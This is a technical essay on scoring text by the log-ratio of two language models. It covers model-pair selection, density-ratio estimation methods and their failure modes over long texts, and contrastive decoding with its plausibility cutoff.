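Ren and colleagues raised the AUC for distinguishing known and new bacteria from 0.626 to 0.732 by subtracting the bad model's log-probability. Adding a penalty on large weights in the bad model raised it to 0.755. At a threshold that detects 80% of positives, the false-alarm rate fell from 66% to 47%. Unlike the log-probability, the log-ratio was roughly independent of a sequence's GC-content (its share of guanine and cytosine).

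For example, suppose 70% of the letters in the known bacteria's DNA are G or C, and the letters are otherwise random. Take two sequences of 250 letters, one with 175 G's and C's and one with 125. Because of GC-content alone, the first sequence's log-probability under the good model is 42 nats higher than the second's. Now suppose that 10% of the letters in the bad model's training data mutate at random. The share of G and C in that data falls to 67.3%, so the gap under the bad model is still 36 nats, and the log-ratios of the two sequences differ by only 6 nats.

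Too much mutation weakens the bad model's correction. At a rate of 20%, the leftover difference in this example doubles to 12 nats, and at 75% the letters are completely random and the bad model corrects for nothing. With too little mutation, the bad model still learns the patterns that identify the known bacteria, so the subtraction removes those too. Ren and colleagues tuned the rate on a separate set of new bacteria and found that rates between 10% and 20% worked well in most of their experiments.

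The same method had a much larger effect on images. A model trained on pictures of clothes gave higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothes, mainly because the pictures of digits have more black background. Using these probabilities to detect unfamiliar images gave an AUC of 0.089, far worse than guessing. Using the likelihood ratio between this model and a bad model trained on perturbed pictures of clothes raised the AUC to 0.994.

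Ren and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to tell original from mutated DNA. It had an AUC of only 0.635 on the new bacteria, perhaps because it learned little beyond how to spot mutations. They found that the ratio worked better on bacteria genetically further from the known ones. Even with a well-matched pair of models, small differences in the property are hard to detect.

Using this method on language requires an edit that changes only the property we want to measure. For harmlessness, the closest equivalent would be to rewrite each harmless answer as a harmful one while keeping its topic, dialect, length and tone. Random typos would not work, because the resulting score would mostly measure spelling.

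### Picking two published models

Many builders would rather choose two existing models than train their own. *Dr. SoW* ("density ratio of strong over weak"; Xu, Xu et al., 2024) tested how well this works for labelling preference data. The good model does well on tests of human preference, and the bad model is from the same family but does worse. The response with the higher log-ratio gets the label "preferred".

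Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,850 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, verified by people. To measure how far apart two models were, they subtracted one model's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat ability, from the other's and called the result the alignment gap. Across 221 pairs of Llama and Mistral models, accuracy rose strongly with the gap. When the gap was near zero, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. They concluded that builders should look for a large gap, and called this the strong-over-weak hypothesis.

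The 221 pairs are somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests. The study had ten Llama models and eleven Mistral models, and 221 is 10² + 11², so the count appears to include each pair in both orders and each model paired with itself. If so, there are only 100 distinct pairs. Swapping the two models reverses every ranking, which turns an accuracy of 70% into 30%, so a line fitted through all the points would pass through 50% at zero gap whatever the models were like. Part of the correlation also reflects that it is better to put the stronger model in the numerator. Still, 100 pairs are a reasonable amount of evidence that the gap matters.

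Xu and colleagues note one exception, Meta's official Llama 3 8B Instruct. It had the highest ArenaHard score of the Llama models but made a worse reward than that score would predict. They suggest that its score came less from being closer to human preferences than from more intensive training on example answers. If so, the benchmark gap partly reflected something other than the property we want. Most of the other tuned Llama models also shared a starting point that Meta's model did not, so Meta's probably differed from them in other ways too.

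The gap helps explain another of their results. Some models go through several rounds of DPO, the preference-training method of Rafailov and colleagues, and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. The implicit-reward formula suggests pairing each model with its own reference, but Xu and colleagues got better rewards by using a much earlier model as the denominator. Two of the successive Mistral models had ArenaHard scores of 15.5 and 16.7, which left very little difference for a ratio to measure. The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum, which a single round may not do.

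### When a larger gap makes the score worse

A table in the same paper points the other way. It compares three versions of one Mistral model. The base version has only learned to predict text. The SFT version (for supervised fine-tuning) has also trained on example conversations, and the DPO version has had preference training on top of that. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, in percent:

| Ratio | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
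|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| DPO over SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |

DPO over SFT does better overall than DPO over base, and almost 20 points better on safety. The strong-over-weak hypothesis predicts the opposite, since the base model is the weakest of the three. The wider gap between DPO and base helps only on hard chat.

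The log-ratios add up in a way that explains this:

log(DPO / base) = log(DPO / SFT) + log(SFT / base).

The score with the wider gap equals the score with the narrower gap plus the score of SFT over base. On safety, this added term is barely better than guessing. It presumably reflects what the model learned from example conversations, such as the format and tone of a chat assistant, which are mostly irrelevant to whether an answer is safe.

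The extra part must also be large to lower safety accuracy this much. As a rough estimate, if the two parts are independent and normally distributed, the safety accuracies fit an SFT-over-base part that varies about 3.4 times as much between responses as the DPO-over-SFT part. Most of the variation in the score would then come from the part that is almost unrelated to safety.

So a larger gap between the models helps only if the additional difference is in the property we want. Xu and colleagues' advice partly reflects this. They recommend choosing both models from one family and, if the bad model is an SFT model, using a preference-tuned version of it as the good model.

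Xu and colleagues also used the same network as both models, with safety instructions in only one of the prompts, so the pair came close to differing in only one way. The ratio reached 82.3% on the safety questions, nearly the same as DPO over SFT, and between 50% and 58% on everything else. They regard this as a negative result because they wanted a general reward, but it looks rather promising for a builder who wants a score for safety alone.

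Prompts can also change a score in unintended ways. Adding "You are a helpful AI assistant." to the prompt of both the DPO and the SFT model raised reasoning accuracy from 73.8% to 87.8%. The sentence contains no information about mathematics or code, so the original score must have depended a good deal on something like format.

### Training on the labels

Xu and colleagues then used the scores to train Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each prompt they generated 32 responses and labelled the one with the highest log-ratio as preferred and another, chosen at random, as rejected. They used a length threshold to keep the two responses similar in length. In some runs they added instructions to the scoring models' prompts, either about safety or suited to each question's topic.

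| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | ArenaHard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6 | 22.9 | 1,899 | 22.3 |
| SFT over base | 21.3 | 23.3 | 1,720 | 23.5 |
| DPO over SFT | 40.1 | 39.9 | 2,008 | 34.6 |
| DPO over SFT, safety prompt | 44.7 | 30.0 | 2,850 | 39.4 |
| DPO over SFT, prompt by topic | 46.1 | 40.7 | 2,229 | 37.4 |
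| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 48.2 | 55.2 | 1,651 | 30.6 |

AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The judge tends to rate longer answers higher, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for that.

Labels from the likelihood ratio of SFT over base were nearly useless, even though that ratio had an accuracy of 67% on RewardBench. Labels from DPO over SFT produced a large improvement with only slightly longer answers.

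The safety prompt raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions from 82.4% to 91.0%, and overall accuracy from 77.2% to 82.5%. But the model trained on the resulting labels wrote answers 42% longer than the model trained without the prompt. Its raw win rate rose, while its length-controlled win rate fell by almost ten points. The new score was evidently higher for longer responses, or for something that goes with length, and choosing the best of 32 responses left plenty of room for this bias to affect the labels. The length threshold did not prevent this. Anyone who looked only at RewardBench or at the ArenaHard figures, which have no length correction here, would have picked the version with the prompt.

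Xu and colleagues describe their method as competitive with ArmoRM. It scores higher on ArenaHard, but ArmoRM wins by 14 points or more when length is controlled, and its answers are the shortest in the table. For general helpfulness, a good trained reward model still seems better where one is available.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on length. Each pair is a small Llama or Qwen model before and after DPO, and the paper uses their likelihood ratio to steer what the small model writes. The log-ratio correlated strongly with the score from an explicit reward model, and the answers stayed about the same length at every steering strength. If the ratio had substantially favored longer answers, stronger steering should have made the answers longer. This comparison could not detect whether DPO had already lengthened the answers before any steering.

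### A procedure for choosing

Both models should come from the same family, and preferably from the same checkpoint. They need the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), because the ratio for a next token exists only if both models have that token in their vocabulary. Total log-probabilities for finished responses can be compared across different tokenizers, but the models may then assign different probabilities to rare words or code for reasons unrelated to the property. Even contrastive decoding, which uses a small "amateur" as its bad model, normally uses two models from one family. If both models need fine-tuning, they should get the same settings and amount of data.

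The training texts should come from one domain, ideally from a single pool that annotators have sorted by the property. The good and bad sets should have similar shares of each topic, length, dialect and format, which may require dropping or reweighting some texts. This matters even with a single pool, because the texts in the dialect study of detoxified GPT-2 also came from one pool and the labels still introduced a bias. If there is no suitable pool of bad texts, it may be possible to make one by editing the good texts.

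The next step is to measure the gap in the property itself. Both models answer the same prompts, and people rate the answers for harmlessness, accuracy or whatever the score is meant to measure. A general leaderboard is a poor substitute for these ratings, as the Llama 3 8B Instruct example showed. If both a closely related bad model and a more distant one are available, the extra step between them needs its own test, as in the SFT-over-base row above. If that step's accuracy on the property is close to 50%, the closer model is the better choice.

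The same answers can also be used to compare the models' style and length. If the good model's answers are much longer, or contain more lists or refusals than the property requires, those features will probably raise the score too. Choosing or training another model is a better fix than subtracting a correction afterwards, because the size of the effect can vary between prompts. The comparison needs to be repeated whenever the scoring models' prompts change.

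## Checking whether the ratio can be estimated

We can compute the log-ratio of two language models exactly for any text, as long as we can read their token probabilities. Whether the result is close to the log-ratio of the two underlying sources is a different matter. This is easy to overlook because the computation always returns a number and never an error bar. Let G and B be the true distributions of the good and bad sources, and let Ĝ and B̂ be the language models fitted to them. Leaving out the prompt,

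log [Ĝ(y) / B̂(y)] = log [G(y) / B(y)] + e_G(y) − e_B(y),

where e_G(y) = log Ĝ(y) − log G(y) is the good model's error on the text and e_B(y) is the bad model's.

Errors that both models share cancel out. If both give an unusual drug name a log-probability that is 3 nats too low, the score doesn't change. If the good model's log-probability is 3 nats too low and the bad model's is 1 nat too low, the score is 2 nats too low and the ratio is too low by a factor of 7.4. This is another reason to start both models from the same checkpoint.

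The error matters when the models stand in for something larger, such as all harmless and all toxic comments. There is no such error when an auditor asks which of two available models wrote a text, because those models are themselves the sources.

Ordinary training keeps each model's error small on text from its own source, but scoring a comment requires an accurate probability from both models. The good model isn't trained to predict toxic comments well, nor the bad model harmless ones. The estimate is therefore most reliable on texts that both sources produce fairly often, and it gets worse as the overlap between the sources shrinks.

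### Dividing, classifying and least squares

Statisticians generally advise against estimating the ratio by fitting two models and dividing their probabilities, although this is the obvious method. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011) write in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* that it performs poorly in practice, and *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) explains that the division magnifies the estimation errors. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.010 and 0.001 but the estimates are 0.009 and 0.002, each estimate is off by 0.001 and the ratio falls from 10 to 4.5, mostly because of the error in the denominator.

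The alternative is to estimate the ratio directly from samples. One way is to train a classifier to tell good texts from bad ones. Let p be the share of good texts in the training data, and let f(y) be the classifier's logit, so that its probability for "good" is 1/(1 + e^{−f(y)}). With the usual logistic loss, a text y contributes on average

p·G(y)·log(1 + e^{−f(y)}) + (1 − p)·B(y)·log(1 + e^{f(y)}).

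If the classifier is flexible enough, it can choose f(y) separately for each text. Setting the derivative with respect to f(y) to zero gives

e^{f(y)} = p·G(y) / [(1 − p)·B(y)], so f(y) = log [G(y) / B(y)] + log [p / (1 − p)].

The logit is therefore the log-ratio plus a constant, which is zero when the two samples are the same size. For example, suppose there are 1,000 good texts and 4,000 bad ones, and the classifier gives a text a 0.6 probability of being good. Its logit is 0.405, and adding log 4 to correct for the unequal sample sizes gives 1.79 nats, a ratio of 6. Gutmann and colleagues point out that this method needs only samples, so it works when nobody can compute either source's probabilities.

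A different way is to fit the ratio by least squares. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, start from the average squared error of an estimate r̂ over texts from the bad source. Write r for the true ratio G/B. Since B(y)·r(y) = G(y), expanding the square gives

½ Σ B(y) [r̂(y) − r(y)]² = ½ Σ B(y) r̂(y)² − Σ G(y) r̂(y) + constant.

The unknown r now appears only in the constant, which does not affect the best r̂. We can estimate the other two sums by averaging r̂² over a sample of bad texts and r̂ over a sample of good texts.

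Kanamori and colleagues write r̂ as a weighted sum of non-negative features φ₁, φ₂ and so on. Their first method, LSIF (least-squares importance fitting), requires the weights to be non-negative and needs a quadratic-programming solver. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops this requirement and penalises the squares of the weights. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the practical advantage: the best weights α then come from a single system of linear equations,

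α = (H + γI)⁻¹ h.

Here H is the matrix of averages of φⱼφₖ over the bad texts, h is the vector of averages of φⱼ over the good texts, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the size of the penalty.

The weights are easy to calculate when the only two features are "contains no insult" and "contains an insult". If 99% of good texts and 40% of bad texts contain no insult, the weight for "contains no insult" without a penalty is 0.99/0.40, or 2.48. A penalty of γ = 0.1 reduces it to 0.99/0.50, or 1.98.

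Least squares measures errors in the ratio itself, so high ratios can dominate the fit. A 10% error on a ratio of 1,000 produces a million times the squared error of a 10% error on a ratio of 1. For long texts, where ratios easily reach the millions, a loss based on the log-ratio is a better choice.

### Is it better to estimate the ratio directly?

The usual argument for estimating the ratio directly is that we shouldn't solve a harder problem on the way to an easier one. *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing* (Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues, 2009) calls this Vapnik's principle. For example, if two sources write the same kind of English and differ only in how often they insult people, a ratio estimator only has to learn about insults, while a density model has to learn the whole language.

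Kanamori and colleagues limit this objection to cases where good density models are unavailable, so I don't want to overstate it for language.

 

Pretrained language models are very good density models, and two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share most of their errors. They also compute a text's probability exactly, as a product of next-token probabilities, so the ratio has no numerical integration error. Some models of continuous data do have to integrate numerically to get a probability. For these, Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026) found it worthwhile to track the ratio in a single integration, because two separate ones compound the error (*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*).

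A classifier that estimates the ratio directly may also rely on the shortcuts described earlier, which may be why Ren and colleagues' DNA classifier did worse than their ratio. Direct estimation makes the most sense for short texts, or when one source is available only as samples.

### Three ways for overlap to fail

Every method needs texts that both sources produce. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) survey ratio estimation for sequences across the sciences and distinguish three levels of difficulty.

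With no coverage, the good source produces some texts that the bad source never does, so the ratio for those texts has a zero in the denominator. With thin overlap, the ratio is defined for every text but has no upper limit, and its variance may be infinite. With singularity, the two sources have essentially no texts in common, as would happen if one source signed every response and the other never did.

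A lack of coverage is easy to miss with language models because they normally give every token some positive probability, so the computed ratio is finite even where the true one does not exist. If the bad source is a forum that closed in 2015, the bad model will still return a probability for a sentence about a drug approved in 2024, and that probability reflects how the model extrapolates. Chen and colleagues say that least-squares fitting has the same problem. They warn against treating missing coverage as mere high variance, because capping the ratio makes the numbers stable but the data still contain no information about the right value.

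Chen and colleagues also argue that a gap at a single step makes two sources singular over the whole sequence, but this claim is too strong. Suppose the good source opens 10% of its responses with a word that the bad source never uses. The ratio fails for those responses, but the other 90% can still have ordinary ratios. If the good source had a 10% chance of using such a word at every position, only 0.5% of its 50-token responses would contain no such word, so the sources would be close to singular for long texts.

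The overlap coefficient measures how much two distributions share by summing the smaller of G(y) and B(y) over all texts. It is 1 for identical sources and 0 for sources with no texts in common. A classifier gives a quick upper limit on it, because when good and bad texts are equally common, no classifier can have an error rate below half the coefficient. If a classifier is right on 99.5% of new texts, the coefficient is at most 0.01.

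### Why long texts are harder

The overlap between the good and bad sources shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Let r be the ratio G/B for a single token drawn from the bad source. Its average is Σ B × (G/B) = Σ G = 1. Its variance is the χ²-divergence, so the average of r² is 1 + χ².

The ratio w for a text of T tokens is the product of the token ratios. If these are independent and all have the same distribution, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

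average of w² = (average of r²)^T = (1 + χ²)^T.

A χ² of 0.05 is small. We get it when a token has two possible values, and the good source picks one of them 61% of the time and the bad source 50%. Over 200 tokens, though, the average of w² is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, while the average of w is still 1. Most texts from the bad source have ratios far below 1, and a few have enormous ones.

Tokens in real text depend on each other, so the formula is only a guide. Chen and colleagues note that the growth generally remains exponential when the dependence weakens with distance.

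This matters when we use samples from one source to learn about the other, for example by reweighting the bad model's responses to estimate how often the good model would refuse. It doesn't make scoring one text with two given models any harder. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that a sample much larger than 1 + χ² guarantees an accurate answer for any bounded quantity. Here that means far more than 17,000 responses.

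This guarantee can overstate the required sample size. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting it is about e^{D(G‖B)}, where D(G‖B) is the KL divergence. In the example, each token contributes 0.025 nats, so 200 tokens contribute 5 nats and require a sample of only about 150. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the gap to a few huge ratios, which dominate an average of squares but affect the KL divergence less because it averages logarithms. Even so, e^{D(G‖B)} grows exponentially with length.

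### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that classifiers usually estimate the ratio well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats and often very badly when it is higher. They call a divergence above that level a density chasm.

To find the cause, they built a problem with no other source of error. They compared an extremely narrow normal distribution with a broad one, using a classifier that had the right form and a single unknown parameter, which they estimated by grid search. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the truth, and each fixed reduction in error required multiplying the number of samples. The KL divergence in this problem is only about 13 nats, so 20 nats is a rough guide, not a safe limit.

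*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) gives a simple example of how estimating the ratio can fail. Good samples come from a normal distribution with mean m and bad samples from one with mean −m, both with standard deviation 1. The true log-ratio at a point x is 2mx, so a logistic classifier should learn a slope of 2m. But if every good sample is positive and every bad one is negative, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so the fitted slope grows without bound. Only a sample on the wrong side of zero prevents this, and the number of samples needed to get one grows exponentially with m².

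With m = 4, the KL divergence is 32 nats and the correct slope is 8. If we draw 10,000 samples from each source, there is a slightly better than even chance that none falls on the wrong side. The classifier then has perfect accuracy, so a builder who looks only at accuracy would think the estimate was excellent, even though the data cannot determine whether the slope should be 8 or 80.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), building on *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), proves that with n samples from each source, no method can guarantee a lower bound on the KL divergence above roughly log n, if the guarantee must hold with high confidence for every pair of distributions. With 10,000 samples from each source, the limit is about 9.2 nats. Guaranteeing 20 nats would take about 485 million. Methods can exceed this limit only by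 making assumptions about the distributions.

The KL divergence of a response is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so text reaches 20 nats quickly. At 0.1 nats per token, it takes 200 tokens. That is a moderate gap, corresponding to one source choosing a word 72% of the time where the other chooses it 50% of the time.

### Estimating one token at a time

Language models avoid much of this problem because they learn the ratio one token at a time instead of for a whole response at once. The gap at each token is perhaps 0.1 nats, far smaller than the gaps that make the ratio hard to estimate. This also provides more training examples, since 1,000 responses of 200 tokens each contain 200,000 predictions.

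A classifier can also work token by token, but its odds need a correction. If it learns to distinguish good from bad beginnings of texts, its odds after each new token reflect all the tokens so far. Chen and colleagues show that dividing the ratio for the longer beginning by the ratio for the shorter one gives the ratio for the new token alone. If the ratio is 6 before a token and 12 after it, the token's own ratio is 2. Multiplying the uncorrected values would count the early tokens again at every step.

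When we work token by token, the errors add up. Suppose each token's log-ratio is off by 0.05 nats in a 400-token response. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by 0.05 × √400 = 1 nat. If they all have the same sign, the total is off by 0.05 × 400 = 20 nats. Chen and colleagues stress that taking logarithms does not guarantee that the errors will mostly cancel.

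Errors with the same sign seem quite likely. If the bad model had less training on formal prose, it will probably assign too little probability to most tokens in a formal answer, which raises the answer's score. An error of 20 nats doesn't affect the ranking of two responses with the same length and style, since both scores contain it. But it can easily reverse the ranking when only one response is formal, or when one is twice as long as the other.

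The models must also predict tokens after unfamiliar openings. When the bad model scores a careful medical answer, each prediction follows a passage that the source of its training data would rarely have produced. The gap at each step may be small on average, but the model learned to make these predictions from different texts.

### Bridging the chasm

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to put intermediate distributions between the two sources and estimate the ratio in stages. With distributions p₀ to pₘ, where p₀ is the good source and pₘ the bad one,

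log (p₀/pₘ) = log (p₀/p₁) + log (p₁/p₂) + … + log (pₘ₋₁/pₘ).

This is called telescoping. A separate classifier estimates each term. The two distributions it compares are harder to tell apart than the original pair, which makes their ratio easier to estimate. For two normal distributions of equal width, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between their means. Splitting that distance into ten equal steps therefore replaces one divergence of 40 nats with ten of 0.4 nats each.

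For continuous data, Rhodes and colleagues make intermediate samples by taking weighted sums of a good and a bad sample. For discrete data, they take some positions from one sample and the rest from the other. Doing this with text would join the start of one response to the end of another, and a classifier could learn to detect the join.

Telescoping only helps when we have to estimate the ratio from samples. If every intermediate distribution is a language model with known probabilities, the middle terms cancel exactly, so the sum equals the log-ratio of the first and last models.

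*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) raised a serious objection to telescoping. Each classifier learns from two neighbouring distributions, but we then use all the classifiers on the same text, which may look like neither of those two. Rhodes and two colleagues had noticed this mismatch and found that it caused no trouble in their experiments. All three also co-wrote the 2023 paper, which found that the mismatch does cause trouble.

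Srivastava and colleagues tested telescoping on two well-separated normal distributions with three intermediate ones. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on samples from its own training distributions. But the classifiers and their combined estimate were inaccurate on samples from the two original distributions.

Their alternative is a single classifier with a class for each source and at least one more class for an auxiliary distribution that overlaps both. If the classes are equally common, the best possible classifier gives class i a probability proportional to pᵢ(x). The difference between the log-probabilities for "good" and "bad" is then the log-ratio, wherever any of the distributions has samples. The auxiliary samples fill the gap between the sources, and training uses all of the samples for every output.

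The table compares the methods on normal distributions. The first two rows show estimates of the KL divergence between one-dimensional sources, and the last two show mutual information, which is also a KL divergence, in 40 and 320 dimensions. All values are in nats.

| True value | Ordinary classifier | Telescoping | Multi-class classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
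| 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The ordinary classifier returns between 20 and 29 nats in every row, so we can infer little about the true gap from an estimate in that range. The multi-class method is far better, though it overshoots by 20% in the third row. Its estimates can exceed the log n limit because its quadratic model has exactly the right form for normal distributions. It also did well on some distributions that did not fit this form and on images of handwritten characters.

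Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bounds on the error and that the choice of auxiliary distribution strongly affects the result. For text, responses from a model partway between the two sources might work, but that would need testing.

Two other remedies are less suited to text. Choi and colleagues map both sources into a shared space with an invertible function before estimating the ratio. This preserves the true ratio, but it also preserves the KL divergence, and Srivastava and colleagues got estimates of only 14 to 15 nats with it in the first two rows of the table. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate steps with a continuous path and proves guarantees on the error. The path gradually mixes data with normally distributed noise, which has no direct equivalent for tokens.

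### Checks to run before using a score

A builder can check how much the two models' distributions overlap by sampling about 1,000 responses from each model to the same prompts. The builder should sample from the unmodified token probabilities, because settings that cut off or sharpen them change the distribution.

The simplest check is to plot two histograms of the log-ratio, one for the good model's responses and one for the bad model's. Every text with a log-ratio of s is e^s times as probable under the good model, so at each value of s the good model's histogram should be e^s times as high as the bad model's. At 2.3 nats, for instance, it should be about ten times as high. Apart from sampling noise, this always holds, so a clear failure means there is a bug, such as a missing end marker.

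The same plot is more informative with new texts from the two original sources, because it tests whether the models' ratio matches the density ratio. A score of 2.3 nats should mean that a text is about ten times as common in the good source as in the bad one. If texts with that score are only four times as common, the score overstates the evidence. Repeating the plot for short and long texts shows whether errors build up with length.

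The plot can only test values of s that occur in both samples. If the log-ratio is roughly normally distributed, as a sum over many tokens often is, the relation between the histograms fixes their shape. With a KL divergence of D, the means are D and −D and both variances are 2D. This gives the following figures:

| KL divergence (nats) | Tokens needed at 0.1 nats each | Good texts that score below zero | e^D |
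|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 24% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 50 | 5.7% | 150 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.08% | 485 million |
| 40 | 400 | 0.0004% | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

At 20 nats, we would expect about one in 1,000 good texts to score below zero. The histograms barely overlap, so we have almost no data for checking the scores in between.

The effective sample size summarises the overlap in one number. For each response from the bad model, compute the weight w = e^s, and then

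effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If five responses have log-ratios of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 6, the last one has a weight of 403 and the other four weigh about 4 in total. The effective sample size is 1.02, so any reweighted average would depend almost entirely on one response.

A high effective sample size can be misleading. If the samples from the bad model include none of the kind of text that the good model usually writes, all the weights are small and similar, and the overlap looks fine. The average weight helps to catch this because it should be close to 1. An average of 0.01 suggests that the sample has missed about 99% of the good model's probability. Swapping the models and repeating the calculation with weights e^{−s} also helps, since the overlap can be much worse in one direction. When the effective sample size is too low, *Importance Sampling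 and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests either drawing more samples or bringing the distributions closer together. Because the number of samples needed grows exponentially, only bringing the distributions closer is realistic for long texts.

The KL divergence per token shows how long a text can be before the two models overlap too little for the ratio to be estimated well. Its estimate is the sum of the log-ratios of the good model's responses, divided by their total number of tokens. At 0.02 nats per token, the expected log-ratio of a 200-token response is 4 nats, which a classifier can probably estimate. At 0.5 nats per token, it reaches 20 nats after 40 tokens.

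Plotting the divergence by token position can show what causes it. If most of it comes from the first ten tokens, the models may simply open their responses differently, and giving both the same opening could remove much of the divergence. If it is spread evenly over the response, the options are to score shorter passages, choose a more closely related bad model, or use a ratio with a fixed upper bound.

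## Handling text that both models find improbable

The log-ratio is least reliable in low-density regions, meaning texts to which one or both models give very little probability. Training penalises an error on a token in proportion to how often the token occurs. If a rare token has a true probability P and a model's log-probability for it is off by δ nats, the average loss rises by about

P × (e^δ − 1 − δ).

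If a token's true probability is 3 in a billion and a model's log-probability for it is 10 nats too low, the average loss rises by about 9 times the token's probability, or roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸ nats. An error of only 0.1 nats on a token with a probability of one half raises the loss more than 100,000 times as much, so training is far more likely to correct it. Yet the rare token's error changes the log-ratio by 10 nats, 100 times as much as the common token's error.

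By the same formula, a log-probability that is 10 nats too high adds about 2,400 times as much to the loss as one that is 10 nats too low. The remaining errors on rare tokens are therefore probably underestimates more often than overestimates. When the bad model underestimates a token's probability, the token's score goes up.

### Contrastive decoding

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran into this problem while trying to get better open-ended text from a large model without any training. A large model's most probable continuation is often short and repetitive, while random sampling tends to drift off topic. Small models have the same faults, only worse. Li and colleagues therefore took a large model as the good model and a small one as the bad model, and searched for the continuation y of a prompt x that maximises

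log G(y | x) − log B(y | x).

In one example, Honolulu and Hawaii already appear in the text, and the large model gives a high probability to repeating them. It gives the correct continuation, the year 1961, a probability of only 0.1. The small model gives 1961 a much lower probability, so the log-ratio favours 1961.

The log-ratio also corrects a bad ranking of finished text. On passages from Wikipedia, the large model's average log-probability per token was −0.79 nats for repetitive text, −2.93 for sampled text and −3.20 for the human original, so repetitive text ranked first. The average log-ratios were 0.21, 0.59 and 0.62, respectively, so human text ranked first, though only 0.03 above sampled text.

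Li and colleagues chose the smallest model in the good model's family as the bad model, pairing GPT-2 small with GPT-2 XL and OPT-125M with OPT-13B. Text quality generally rose with the difference in size. However, a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, gave poor text because it makes different mistakes from the large model. The method also didn't help with summarisation, where a small model's most probable output is already good.

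They further weakened the bad model by showing it only the last token of the prompt, so that the ratio would be higher for text that stayed on topic. For GPT-2, they also squared its probabilities and rescaled them, which made its most probable tokens, which are often repetitive, even more probable.

Maximising the log-ratio alone fails badly because it can select tokens to which both models give almost no probability. In the Hawaii example, the token with the highest log-ratio in the vocabulary is "NetMessage", a fragment of computer code that makes no sense in this context. The large model gives it a probability of 3×10⁻⁹ and the small model 8×10⁻¹⁴, so its log-ratio is 10.6 nats, far above that of "1961".

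The opposite failure affects tokens that both models predict easily. The tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability close to 0.99. Because the two probabilities are nearly equal, the log-ratio for "orn" is only 0.0006 nats, lower than that of many wrong endings, even though "orn" is obviously right.

### The plausibility cutoff

Li and colleagues fixed both failures with one rule. At each position, they find the good model's most probable token and keep only the tokens v for which

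G(v) ≥ c × (probability of the top token), with c = 0.1.

They discard the other tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, and score the ones they keep by their log-ratios. A beam search, which keeps the five best partial texts at each step, then looks for the continuation with the highest total score.

The threshold rises with the probability the good model gives its top token. After "unic", that token is "orn", with probability 0.99, so the threshold is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. The other tokens share only about 0.01, so "orn" is the only token left and is chosen whatever its log-ratio. In general, if the top token has probability q, the others share 1 − q, and none of them can reach the threshold c × q once q exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is about 0.91 for c = 0.1.

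"NetMessage" can never pass, because the top token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 has a probability of at least 1/50,000, so the threshold is never below 2×10⁻⁶. In the example, "1961" has a probability of 0.1, so no other token can exceed 0.9. The threshold is therefore at most 0.09, and "1961" always passes.

The table shows results for GPT-2 XL continuing Wikipedia passages by 256 tokens. Diversity is low when a text repeats phrases. MAUVE measures how closely generated texts as a group resemble human ones, and coherence measures how similar the continuation is to the prompt. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches 0.95.

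| Method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Contrastive decoding without the cutoff | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Without the cutoff, the method produces gibberish, so the text never repeats itself, but its perplexity is about 200,000, compared with 18 when the cutoff is used. The method therefore depends on the cutoff at least as much as on the ratio.

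On average across news, Wikipedia and stories, human raters judged contrastive decoding more coherent than nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse. For fluency the ratio was 1.4, and the raters more often preferred nucleus sampling for GPT-2 XL's stories. Researchers have since disputed how large the method's gains are.

The cutoff depends only on the good model's probability. A token with a probability of 0.1 under the good model and 10⁻⁸ under the bad one passes with a log-ratio of 16 nats, much of which could be due to the bad model's error. The cutoff also excludes rare but correct words.

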